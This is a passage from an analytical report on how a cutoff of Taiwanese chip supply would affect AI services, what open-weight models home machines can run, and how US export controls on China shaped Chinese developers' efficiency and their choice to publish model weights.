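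More recent assessments mostly point to a long recovery. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says that building alternative sources of chips will take decades, and the Stimson Center thinks American plants are unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future. But a partial recovery in AI chips would require much less than full replacement. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, TSMC's Arizona plant already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the company plans two advanced packaging plants there. TechSpot reports that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas, and argues that American chip plant construction as a whole would soften the first months of a cutoff.

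If AI companies could outbid everyone else for these plants' output, their own supply might recover well before the world's. Three years seems a reasonable but rough middle guess for a partial recovery.

Economists have modelled the wider damage more carefully. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics analysis of five scenarios for Taiwan, from war to rapprochement. A war between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output. These figures don't directly measure the effect on AI, but a recession on that scale would also reduce what customers could spend on it.

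The research group Epoch AI has studied how the war in Iran would affect the construction of AI data centres. It found that even a long conflict there probably wouldn't matter much to the AI industry unless it escalated dramatically. The main disruption was to natural gas, whose price rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia. Electricity makes up only about 5% of the hourly cost of a new chip in Matsuoka's formula, which helps explain why the effect would be small. A loss of the chips themselves would affect the industry differently, so the finding can't be applied to a chip shortage.

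### Whether the United States or China would gain

The LessWrong post reaches no conclusion about whether the United States or China would fare better. Both depend heavily on Taiwan. In a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, while keeping TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make. Chinese chip plants would probably keep running, but they aren't yet competitive. The outcome depends on how quickly each country could expand its own production, and the post includes a request for someone to model this properly.

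Much also depends on what happens to TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would demolish them. They find sabotage more plausible, because individual engineers could do it without orders and a little contamination can ruin a lithography machine's optics. According to the LessWrong post, China would probably gain little from captured plants because it would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's staff. The post presents a negotiated settlement as a greater concern, since the United States might agree to give China better access to chips.

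*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes how such conflicts played out in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to build powerful AI. In about a third of the recent games, China acted towards Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and its actions led to the seizure of TSMC's plants. Western AI companies then fell well behind, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. These results reflect what the players and the people running the game found plausible, so they aren't independent evidence of how fast a captured plant would recover.

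*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that China's investment in its own chip production would help it endure a shock. Yadav and Reason add that training on older chips may cost at most 10 to 20 times as much as on the latest ones, which a government could decide to pay. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* notes that China would become the world's largest chipmaker if Taiwan and South Korea both stopped making chips. Most chips aren't advanced AI chips, so this might not put China ahead in AI. Stratechery is also concerned that China might destroy TSMC, and argues that China should be able to buy from the company so that it has something to lose by destroying it.

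The amateur simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* models two fictional companies from the scenario *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the leading American developer has about nine times the computing power of its Chinese rival, but the Chinese company grows faster and would catch up in January 2031 without a war. In the simulation, an invasion of Taiwan in 2026 cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 18. In one version, where progress depends directly on computing, the two companies have done equal amounts of computing after about three and a half years, even though the American company has absorbed its domestic rivals.

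The result depends almost entirely on one choice in the post's code, which cuts only the American chip supply and lets the Chinese company's computing keep growing about fivefold a year. The post says that an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the calculation leaves out the LessWrong post's argument that China would lose its foreign chips too.

### What a freeze would do to users

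None of these works simulates how people would choose between AI models if chip production suddenly stopped. Matsuoka's model comes closest. Combining its growth rates with the recovery estimates gives a rough idea of how many users a halt in production would leave without service.

Suppose data centres are just meeting demand when new chips stop arriving, and the old ones keep working. Matsuoka expects the amount of data read per token to fall by 30% a year, so the same chips could serve 1.8 times as many tokens after 20 months. The paper also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast in which demand grows about 2.2-fold a year, reaching 3.7 times its starting level after 20 months. Customers would then want twice as many tokens as the data centres could supply, rising to 3.7 times as many after three years.

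If a recession slowed demand growth to 1.5-fold a year, demand after 20 months would exceed what the data centres could supply by only about 8%. A war that destroyed the chip supply might also reduce demand enough for most existing users to keep roughly the service they had before.

If demand far exceeded supply, higher prices or quotas would determine who went without. Given Matsuoka's prices, chip owners would have good reason to stop hosting cheap open-weight models before closed ones. The first people to look for a home machine might then be those who already used open-weight models in the cloud. They could keep using the same models, or smaller versions of them, though new machines would be scarce too.

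## Hardware measurements: what ordinary machines can run and who holds the advanced chips

People who lost their hosted model would need a machine with enough memory to hold a copy, because a model that doesn't fit runs very slowly or not at all. The parameters alone take up:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models at 16 or 8 bits per parameter. Users can then shrink a copy by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Home users commonly choose 4 bits. At that size, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB (32 × 4 ÷ 8), and GLM-5.2, with 744 billion, needs 372 GB.

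| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 180 billion | 360 GB | 180 GB | 90 GB |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives almost the same figure, about 1,490 GB at 16 bits, for GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size. Headline sizes are slightly imprecise, though. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* counts about 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.2's files, or 377 GB at 4 bits.

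A running model also needs working memory, mostly for the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated what size of model fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card, which has 32 GB of memory. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter (slightly more than 4 bits), about 7 GB of cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for supporting software. On those assumptions, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 26.5 GB in total, and the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters.

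Long answers lower that limit. Models that reason at length before answering could already average 20,000 tokens of output in 2025, which increases the cache to about 16 GB. By the same arithmetic, the card can then hold only about 25 billion parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter model no longer fits. The card's owner can move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, which makes it much slower, or compress the parameters further, at some loss of quality.

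GLM-5.2 is far outside this range. It can run at 4 bits on Nvidia's under-desk DGX Station workstation or on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, according to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Few individuals would buy eight of those cards.

### How fast a home machine answers

Memory bandwidth limits speed at home as it does in data centres. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limit for a machine that serves one person:

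tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read

A current high-end phone can read about 77 GB a second from memory. If it runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, it can produce at most about 19 tokens a second.

Using bandwidth figures from Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* and from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the limits for a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits are:

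| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top MacBook Pro (M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 112 tokens/s |
| H100 data-centre chip | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 209 tokens/s |

People read at roughly 5 tokens a second, so all three are fast enough for conversation, but longer jobs are more of a problem. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 used an average of 43,000 tokens per test task. A 32-billion-parameter model that wrote as much would need at least 6 minutes on the gaming card and 19 on the laptop.

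Real machines fall short of these limits, and expensive ones can fall further short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7–8 billion parameters answering one user at a time. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reached only 27%. The H100's speed advantage over the L4 was therefore about a third of what their specifications imply. The L4 isn't a gaming card, but the result suggests that a lone user loses less speed by running a small model at home than a comparison of specifications would indicate.

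Data centres serve many people with each read of the model's weights, which raises total output but not the speed for any one user. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts that speed at no more than 48 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on an H100. Faster answers require either faster memory or fewer bytes read per token, and someone at home who can't buy new hardware can only reduce the bytes.

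Mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.2 read fewer bytes because they activate only some of their parameters for each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares this design with an ordinary one on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits generates 8–12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, and it generates 40–60 tokens a second.

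### Better models on the same machines

The same article has the strongest evidence that machines people already own can run capable models. The top MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, while its memory bandwidth rose by about half. Over those two years, the top score among open-weight models it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47, has 284 billion parameters, and a programmer compressed it to 81 GB by storing most of them at about 2 bits each. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only 15 GB.

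*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from uncompressed copies of the models run in data centres. The article estimates that quantising a model to 4 bits lowers its score by 1–3 points, and that speed drops by 30–50% once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens. Even so, a laptop bought in 2024 could do far more in 2026 than when it was new.

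The improvement has continued since then. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a newer scale, the Progress Index, on which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320. That model has 180 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it would take up 90 GB and fit on that laptop. The best open-weight model in the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 341 but has 2.8 trillion parameters. Among models small enough for a gaming card, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* is 306.

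The best model that runs on an expensive laptop therefore scores about 21 points below the best large model, and the best that runs on a gaming card scores about 35 below, before any loss from quantisation. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the best small models when it came out in April 2026, scores 254. The best small models have gained about 50 points since then, which is more than their current gap to the best large model.

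### The lag behind the frontier

These comparisons are all among open-weight models. To measure the distance to the frontier, Epoch AI took the best open-weight models that would fit on the top gaming card of the day, up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted a straight line to their best scores over time and another to the best scores of any model, then took the average distance between the two lines in months:

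| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch concludes that a model running on one gaming card can match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024.

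The first three figures are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. The longest lag comes from the only measure based on people's preferences. Epoch warns that the real-world lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. But the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap in those ratings was closing.

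A later comparison shows about the same lag. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 at its medium setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 also had a higher setting, so the comparison slightly favours Qwen.

Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than GPT-5 on multi-step tasks that use tools, by 55 to 46. It scored lower on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, with −42 against −10. Artificial Analysis links this weakness to size, since models with fewer parameters tend to recall fewer facts. Someone who switched to a model of this kind might be content with it for programming but would need to check its factual claims.

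People who can use open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by four months on its Capabilities Index, another combined score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model released by then and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

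That rule counts a statistical near-tie as having caught up. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, but it also relies on the Artificial Analysis index, so it doesn't add much. Its history of the lag is more useful. The lag has varied between about 2 and 10 months since late 2024, so a measurement from a single month is a poor guide to what users would face when a shock came.

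### Why the true gap is probably larger

Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too short an estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The leading closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, so the best public model can be behind the best one that exists.

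The first reason, inflated test scores, matters more for this question than the second, unreleased models. A user who loses access to a frontier service loses a released model, so unreleased ones don't affect how much worse the replacement is. But if test scores are inflated, the user would discover the replacement's weakness only after switching.

There is also some bias the other way, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the stricter figure of six months is probably a better guide than four. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in October 2026.

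The frontier has also moved quickly since May. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's index, shows a top score of 174 in November 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In Epoch's May data, the best closed model scored 159 and the best open-weight model scored 152. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models, which can shift old scores by a few points, but a 15-point rise is nearly twice the average gap Epoch had measured. Open-weight models have improved too, so the current lag could be longer or shorter than it was in May.

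Measuring the lag in months also assumes that frontier models keep improving. If a shock stopped everyone from training larger models, that measure would no longer mean much, and the gap in points would hold steady or shrink as cheaper models caught up.

### Ordinary machines come from the same plants

This is good news only for local users who already have a machine. The RTX 5090 has a Blackwell chip, like Nvidia's data-centre products, and TSMC makes it on the same 4-nanometre process as the previous generation, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. TSMC also makes the processors in MacBooks. A blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of all these chips at about the same time as the supply of chips for AI data centres.

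If TSMC's output fell but did not stop, Nvidia would have to choose which chips to make with its share. The RTX 5090, which has one large die, launched at $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware. A GB300 has two large dies and sells for $55,000 by Matsuoka's figure, or $27,500 per die. Nvidia therefore earns about 14 times as much revenue per large die from data centres. The difference in profit is smaller, because the GB300's price also covers its expensive memory and packaging, but it would still give Nvidia a strong reason to make fewer gaming cards.

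Nvidia's choice would be different if packaging or HBM were in short supply. It needs both to finish its data-centre chips, but it could use the spare wafers for gaming cards. Those cards use GDDR7 memory, which doesn't need to sit beside the processor in an advanced package.

Samsung's South Korean plants could also partly make up for a loss of chips from Taiwan. Samsung made the chip for the RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, which reads 936 GB a second from memory, more than half the RTX 5090's rate. An older design like this would still be useful for local AI. But every other TSMC customer would also go to Samsung first, so a maker of gaming cards might wait a long time.

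The memory shortage of 2026 has already made phones, computers and graphics cards harder to afford. Local AI is especially exposed because it needs machines with more memory than usual. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB, which is all the memory many laptops have.

Machines that people already own are the exception, but most of them can run only small models. The laptop with 128 GB was the most expensive version of an expensive machine, and a typical laptop can run something like the 8-billion-parameter model in the phone example. Probably only a small fraction of AI users could move to a good local model in the first month of a shock, and the shock would stop that fraction from growing.

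### Who owns the advanced chips

A shock could start at any of the few firms that dominate memory and packaging. Ownership of finished chips would matter more to who does well, but owners seldom publish full counts.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies invested $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course for $770 billion over the year. A GB300 costs about $82,500 to install, including Matsuoka's allowance for networking and buildings. As a rough estimate, if half of the year's investment went on such chips, it would pay for about 4.7 million of them. A business that wanted a few hundred would be bidding against these companies.

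Advanced chips are also concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI could track, and China had about 15%. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only about 30 countries with AI data centres. Users everywhere else depend on chips under another government's control. Such a government can act suddenly, as the United States did in June 2026 with its order on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Local models would appeal most in countries without their own data centres, but many of these countries are poor and have few powerful machines.

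### Two years without new chips

If deliveries of advanced chips stopped completely and the existing chips stayed in use, the capacity left after two years would depend on how many chips failed and how much the software improved.

Meta published unusually detailed failure records in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faulty HBM 72 times. If each of those 220 events had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would be:

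220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9%

This is probably too high for permanent losses, because technicians can repair some faults and a restart clears others. But chips may fail more often as they age, and spare parts would be scarce in a shock.

At 9% a year, 83% of the chips would still be working after two years. Better software would let each of them do more. Matsuoka expects the data read per token to fall by 30% a year. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, a study of AI video services, assume a gain in efficiency of only about 10% a year, and call that rate arbitrary. For the world with no shock, Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens all data centres could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year. Taking today's capacity as 1:

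| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen fleet, no better software | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Frozen fleet, 10% less computing per token each year | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Frozen fleet, 30% less data per token each year | 1.30 | 1.69 |
| Fleet that would have existed | 3–4 | 9–16 |

After two years, the frozen fleet could serve between 5% and 19% of the tokens that the growing one would have served. The shortfall comes mainly from the missing growth. Even with no failures, the lowest figure would rise only from about 5% to 6%.

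The frozen fleet could still serve about as many tokens as it does now, and perhaps 70% more. Existing users would lose service only if others outbid them or if their own use grew.

In an informal analysis, Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and warns of a computing shortage even without a shock. At that rate, demand would rise a hundredfold in two years while supply rose at most sixteenfold, so higher prices or quotas would have to limit use. The shortage would be much milder under the Goldman Sachs forecast that Matsuoka cites. Demand after two years would then be about three times what the frozen fleet could serve with the best software in the table.

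Companies could free some capacity by dropping less valuable work, but it's easy to overestimate how much. AI video is known for using a lot of computing, yet Coignion and colleagues estimate that specialised text-to-video services needed about 72,600 chips in 2026, little more than a third of the number in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Stopping training would free far more. A company that used half its chips for training could double the tokens it served by pausing, and without new chips it might see less point in training a much larger model.

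### Who would be served first

A freeze would help the firms that already own the most chips, because it would preserve an advantage that two years of normal growth would mostly erase. If capacity triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new at the end of that year, so a newcomer that bought a tenth of the new capacity would hold nearly 7% of the total. In a freeze, the newcomer could get chips only by buying or renting them from its competitors.

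Established owners would have other advantages. Their old chips are cheap to run, according to Matsuoka's cost comparison. In a shortage, suppliers would have good reason to favour them because they buy in large quantities and can pay in advance. They could also raise prices and spend the profits on whatever new chips were available.

Governments could give themselves priority over other buyers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to fill orders for national defence before their other orders, and the law covers services as well as goods. Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can require some chip plants to prioritise certain orders in a declared supply crisis. Neither power extends to plants in Taiwan, but an American order could cover chips made in Arizona and perhaps computing time in American data centres.

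Chip owners would lose part of their advantage if governments got priority, since a cloud company that had to give the military a tenth of its computing would have less to sell. Some leading developers also own fewer chips than their size suggests. Anthropic, for example, leases Colossus 1 from xAI. A developer in that position can count on the chips only until its contract ends, when the owner might want them back for its own models or ask for a much higher price.

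This argument and the prediction about local models could both come true, though they are often presented as opposites. The largest firms could profit from the shortage and gain market power while their least important customers lose access. If governments and large businesses took most of a fixed supply, independent developers and small teams would have to find alternatives. Whether they then ran weaker models at home would depend on the machines they had bought before the shock.

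## Natural experiment: chip export controls on China

Since October 2022, US export controls have limited Chinese AI developers' access to advanced chips, while their American competitors have kept buying as many as they could get. The American developers serve as a comparison group, which makes the controls a natural experiment. The controls took no model away from most users, so the experiment mainly shows how developers cope with scarcity and whether they keep releasing open-weight models.

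### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe most of the changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's A100 |
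| October 2023 | Stricter limits also cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for most of the world |
| April 2025 | The US halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip for China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again, and soon adds a 15% fee |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
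| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms outside China also need licences |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies |

BIS also controls chipmaking machines, and Holland & Knight (2024) describe a further tightening of those rules in December 2024.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a large gap in the first rule, which blocked only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia used these fuses to slow the A100's links without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. American officials had expected a new chip for China to take years. Nvidia's sales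 to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before BIS closed the gap, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

Nvidia then made the H20, which has far less processing power than an H100 but slightly faster memory. This makes it poor for training but good for inference, so the controls have restricted training models more than running them.

The January 2026 rule relaxed the controls, but with conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it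 had stopped shipping them by mid-November.

The newest rule regulates who uses a chip, wherever it is. A data centre needs a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would be enough to serve an open-weight model to many customers, but would need nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

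### What the controls left available

The controls never cut Chinese developers off completely from advanced chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and CSIS reports that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, owned as many. Nvidia then sold H800s legally in China for a year. CSIS also cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer eventually held about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 30,000 H20s and at least 10,000 of the H100 itself, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China.

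Smuggling apparently became a large business only after BIS banned the H800. Until then, Chinese buyers could get nearly the same chip legally. In mid-2024, journalists interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, or five times as many as in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

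Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the company Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. The November rule is mainly meant to stop this. Data centres that already exceed its limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so its effects have barely begun.

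All this makes it hard to say how scarce chips were. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists known AI clusters, covers only 10–20% of China's estimated computing power. It notes that Chinese owners may have become more secretive as the controls tightened. The experiment tested a shortage of the best chips at normal prices, and firms could still get many of them by other means.

### How developers saved computing

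DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) made the Chinese response famous. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At $2 an hour, that cost about $5.6 million, excluding the many experiments before the final run. At the chip speed in the earlier training example, the final run used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of what the 400-billion-parameter model in that example would need.

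Most of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Training cost depends on the parameters used for each token, and Chinese developers have pushed their share down:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
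| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³). An ordinary model with as many parameters would have needed 33 times as many operations. But the design doesn't reduce the memory needed, since a machine still has to hold every parameter. V4 Pro takes up about 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so a method that suits a data centre with too few chips can produce a model far too large for a home machine. Of the models in the table, only V4 Flash can be compressed enough to fit on an expensive laptop.

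Chinese developers have also shrunk the KV cache, where a model stores results for earlier tokens. In V4, some layers merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then read only the merged entries most relevant to the next token. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry but read every entry. In a conversation of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. The savings are smaller in short conversations. A smaller cache also helps home users, because it frees memory on a graphics card.

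DeepSeek also saves memory by using less precise numbers. It did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, where other developers commonly used 16-bit ones. V4 stores most of its parameters at 4 bits, and DeepSeek rounded them to that precision in the last stage of training so that the model could adjust to the rounding errors. On today's chips, the 4-bit format saves memory but not processing. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could do the same arithmetic up to a third more efficiently.

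Some of DeepSeek's work responded directly to the controls. The H800's main weakness was its slow links between chips, and a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data over those links. DeepSeek wrote software that transfers this data while the chips compute, so they spend less time waiting. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that V3's methods suit slow links so well that DeepSeek probably did train it on H800s, as it said.

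Chinese companies are also trying to replace Nvidia's chips. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and the foundry SMIC is its main hope for making them in China. In February 2025, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS expected that, without the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei and SMIC would remain stuck at 7 nanometres or a flawed 5-nanometre process for many years. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC.

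### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because DeepSeek's engineers had to find better methods while American engineers could add more chips. This reasoning matches John Hicks's theory that when an input becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it.

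CSIS objects that every leading developer was already trying to use computing power more efficiently. High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls began, and CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms were tripling AI's efficiency each year across the industry. Scarcity can't be the only reason developers adopt efficient methods such as mixture-of-experts. The French company Mistral used that design before DeepSeek made it famous, and OpenAI, which faced no export controls, later used it for gpt-oss-120B.

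The deeper disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. With more chips, DeepSeek might have used the same methods to train a much better model. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compares DeepSeek's methods to Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel, which would make oil reserves more valuable. American companies can also copy DeepSeek's published methods and run them on many more chips.

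The Foundation also argued in January 2025 that the controls had not yet fully taken effect, and predicted that the American hardware lead would compound as China's stockpiles aged. CSIS judged that winter's DeepSeek models to be on a par with American models from mid-2024, or roughly half a year behind. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were still about five months behind on Epoch's index. If the hardware gap has grown, the gap between released models has not yet grown with it. But China kept getting access to chips through smuggling and renting, so this doesn't show what a tighter cut would have done.

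*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies with a comparison group. It measures how often developers copied ("forked") software repositories related to language models around major US policy events. Average forks per repository per week rose by 0.143 for repositories linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per repository every eight weeks, and it was largest around the events that restricted advanced chips.

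American developers are the comparison group. If an exciting new model had caused the rise, forks should have gone up in both countries. The comparison can't rule out causes particular to China, such as a state campaign for open-source software at about the same time. And forks measure developers' interest rather than what companies build or users run.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards saving computing power, through more efficient fine-tuning and inference, compression, and AI on small devices. Hanlon found a similar shift in British patents towards machines for Indian cotton. The cotton evidence is stronger because Hanlon could compare many groups of machines within one country.

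*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that, among thirty semiconductor companies, those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That is some evidence against the idea that controls stifle innovation, though patents are a weak measure of whether a company can make a competitive chip.

The controls probably influenced which kinds of efficiency DeepSeek worked on, especially the methods for slow links. There is only weak evidence that the controls made Chinese AI better than it would otherwise have been.

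### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Developers can keep efficient models closed, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the openness of Chinese AI. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's DigiChina project (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), describes several causes of this openness that have little to do with chips.

Many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. The Chinese government had been promoting open-source AI since at least its 2017 development plan, five years before the controls. Publishing weights also gives a laboratory credibility with researchers abroad and attracts users who may later pay for other products. Once several companies had published their weights, the others came under pressure to do the same. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most vocal defenders of closed models, but the company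 released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

State support probably mattered less for DeepSeek itself, which received little or no direct government help before V3. Meinhardt and colleagues think the state has mostly helped by creating good conditions, such as a large supply of trained engineers.

The controls could still have contributed to Chinese companies' decisions to publish their models' weights. A company with few chips can't serve hundreds of millions of people, and DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users for a time after R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of computing power far more likely. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips run the models, which would suit DeepSeek and Z.ai well because they have no large cloud business of their own. This is a weaker explanation for Alibaba, which is China's leading cloud provider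 and has published more than 100 models from one family alone.

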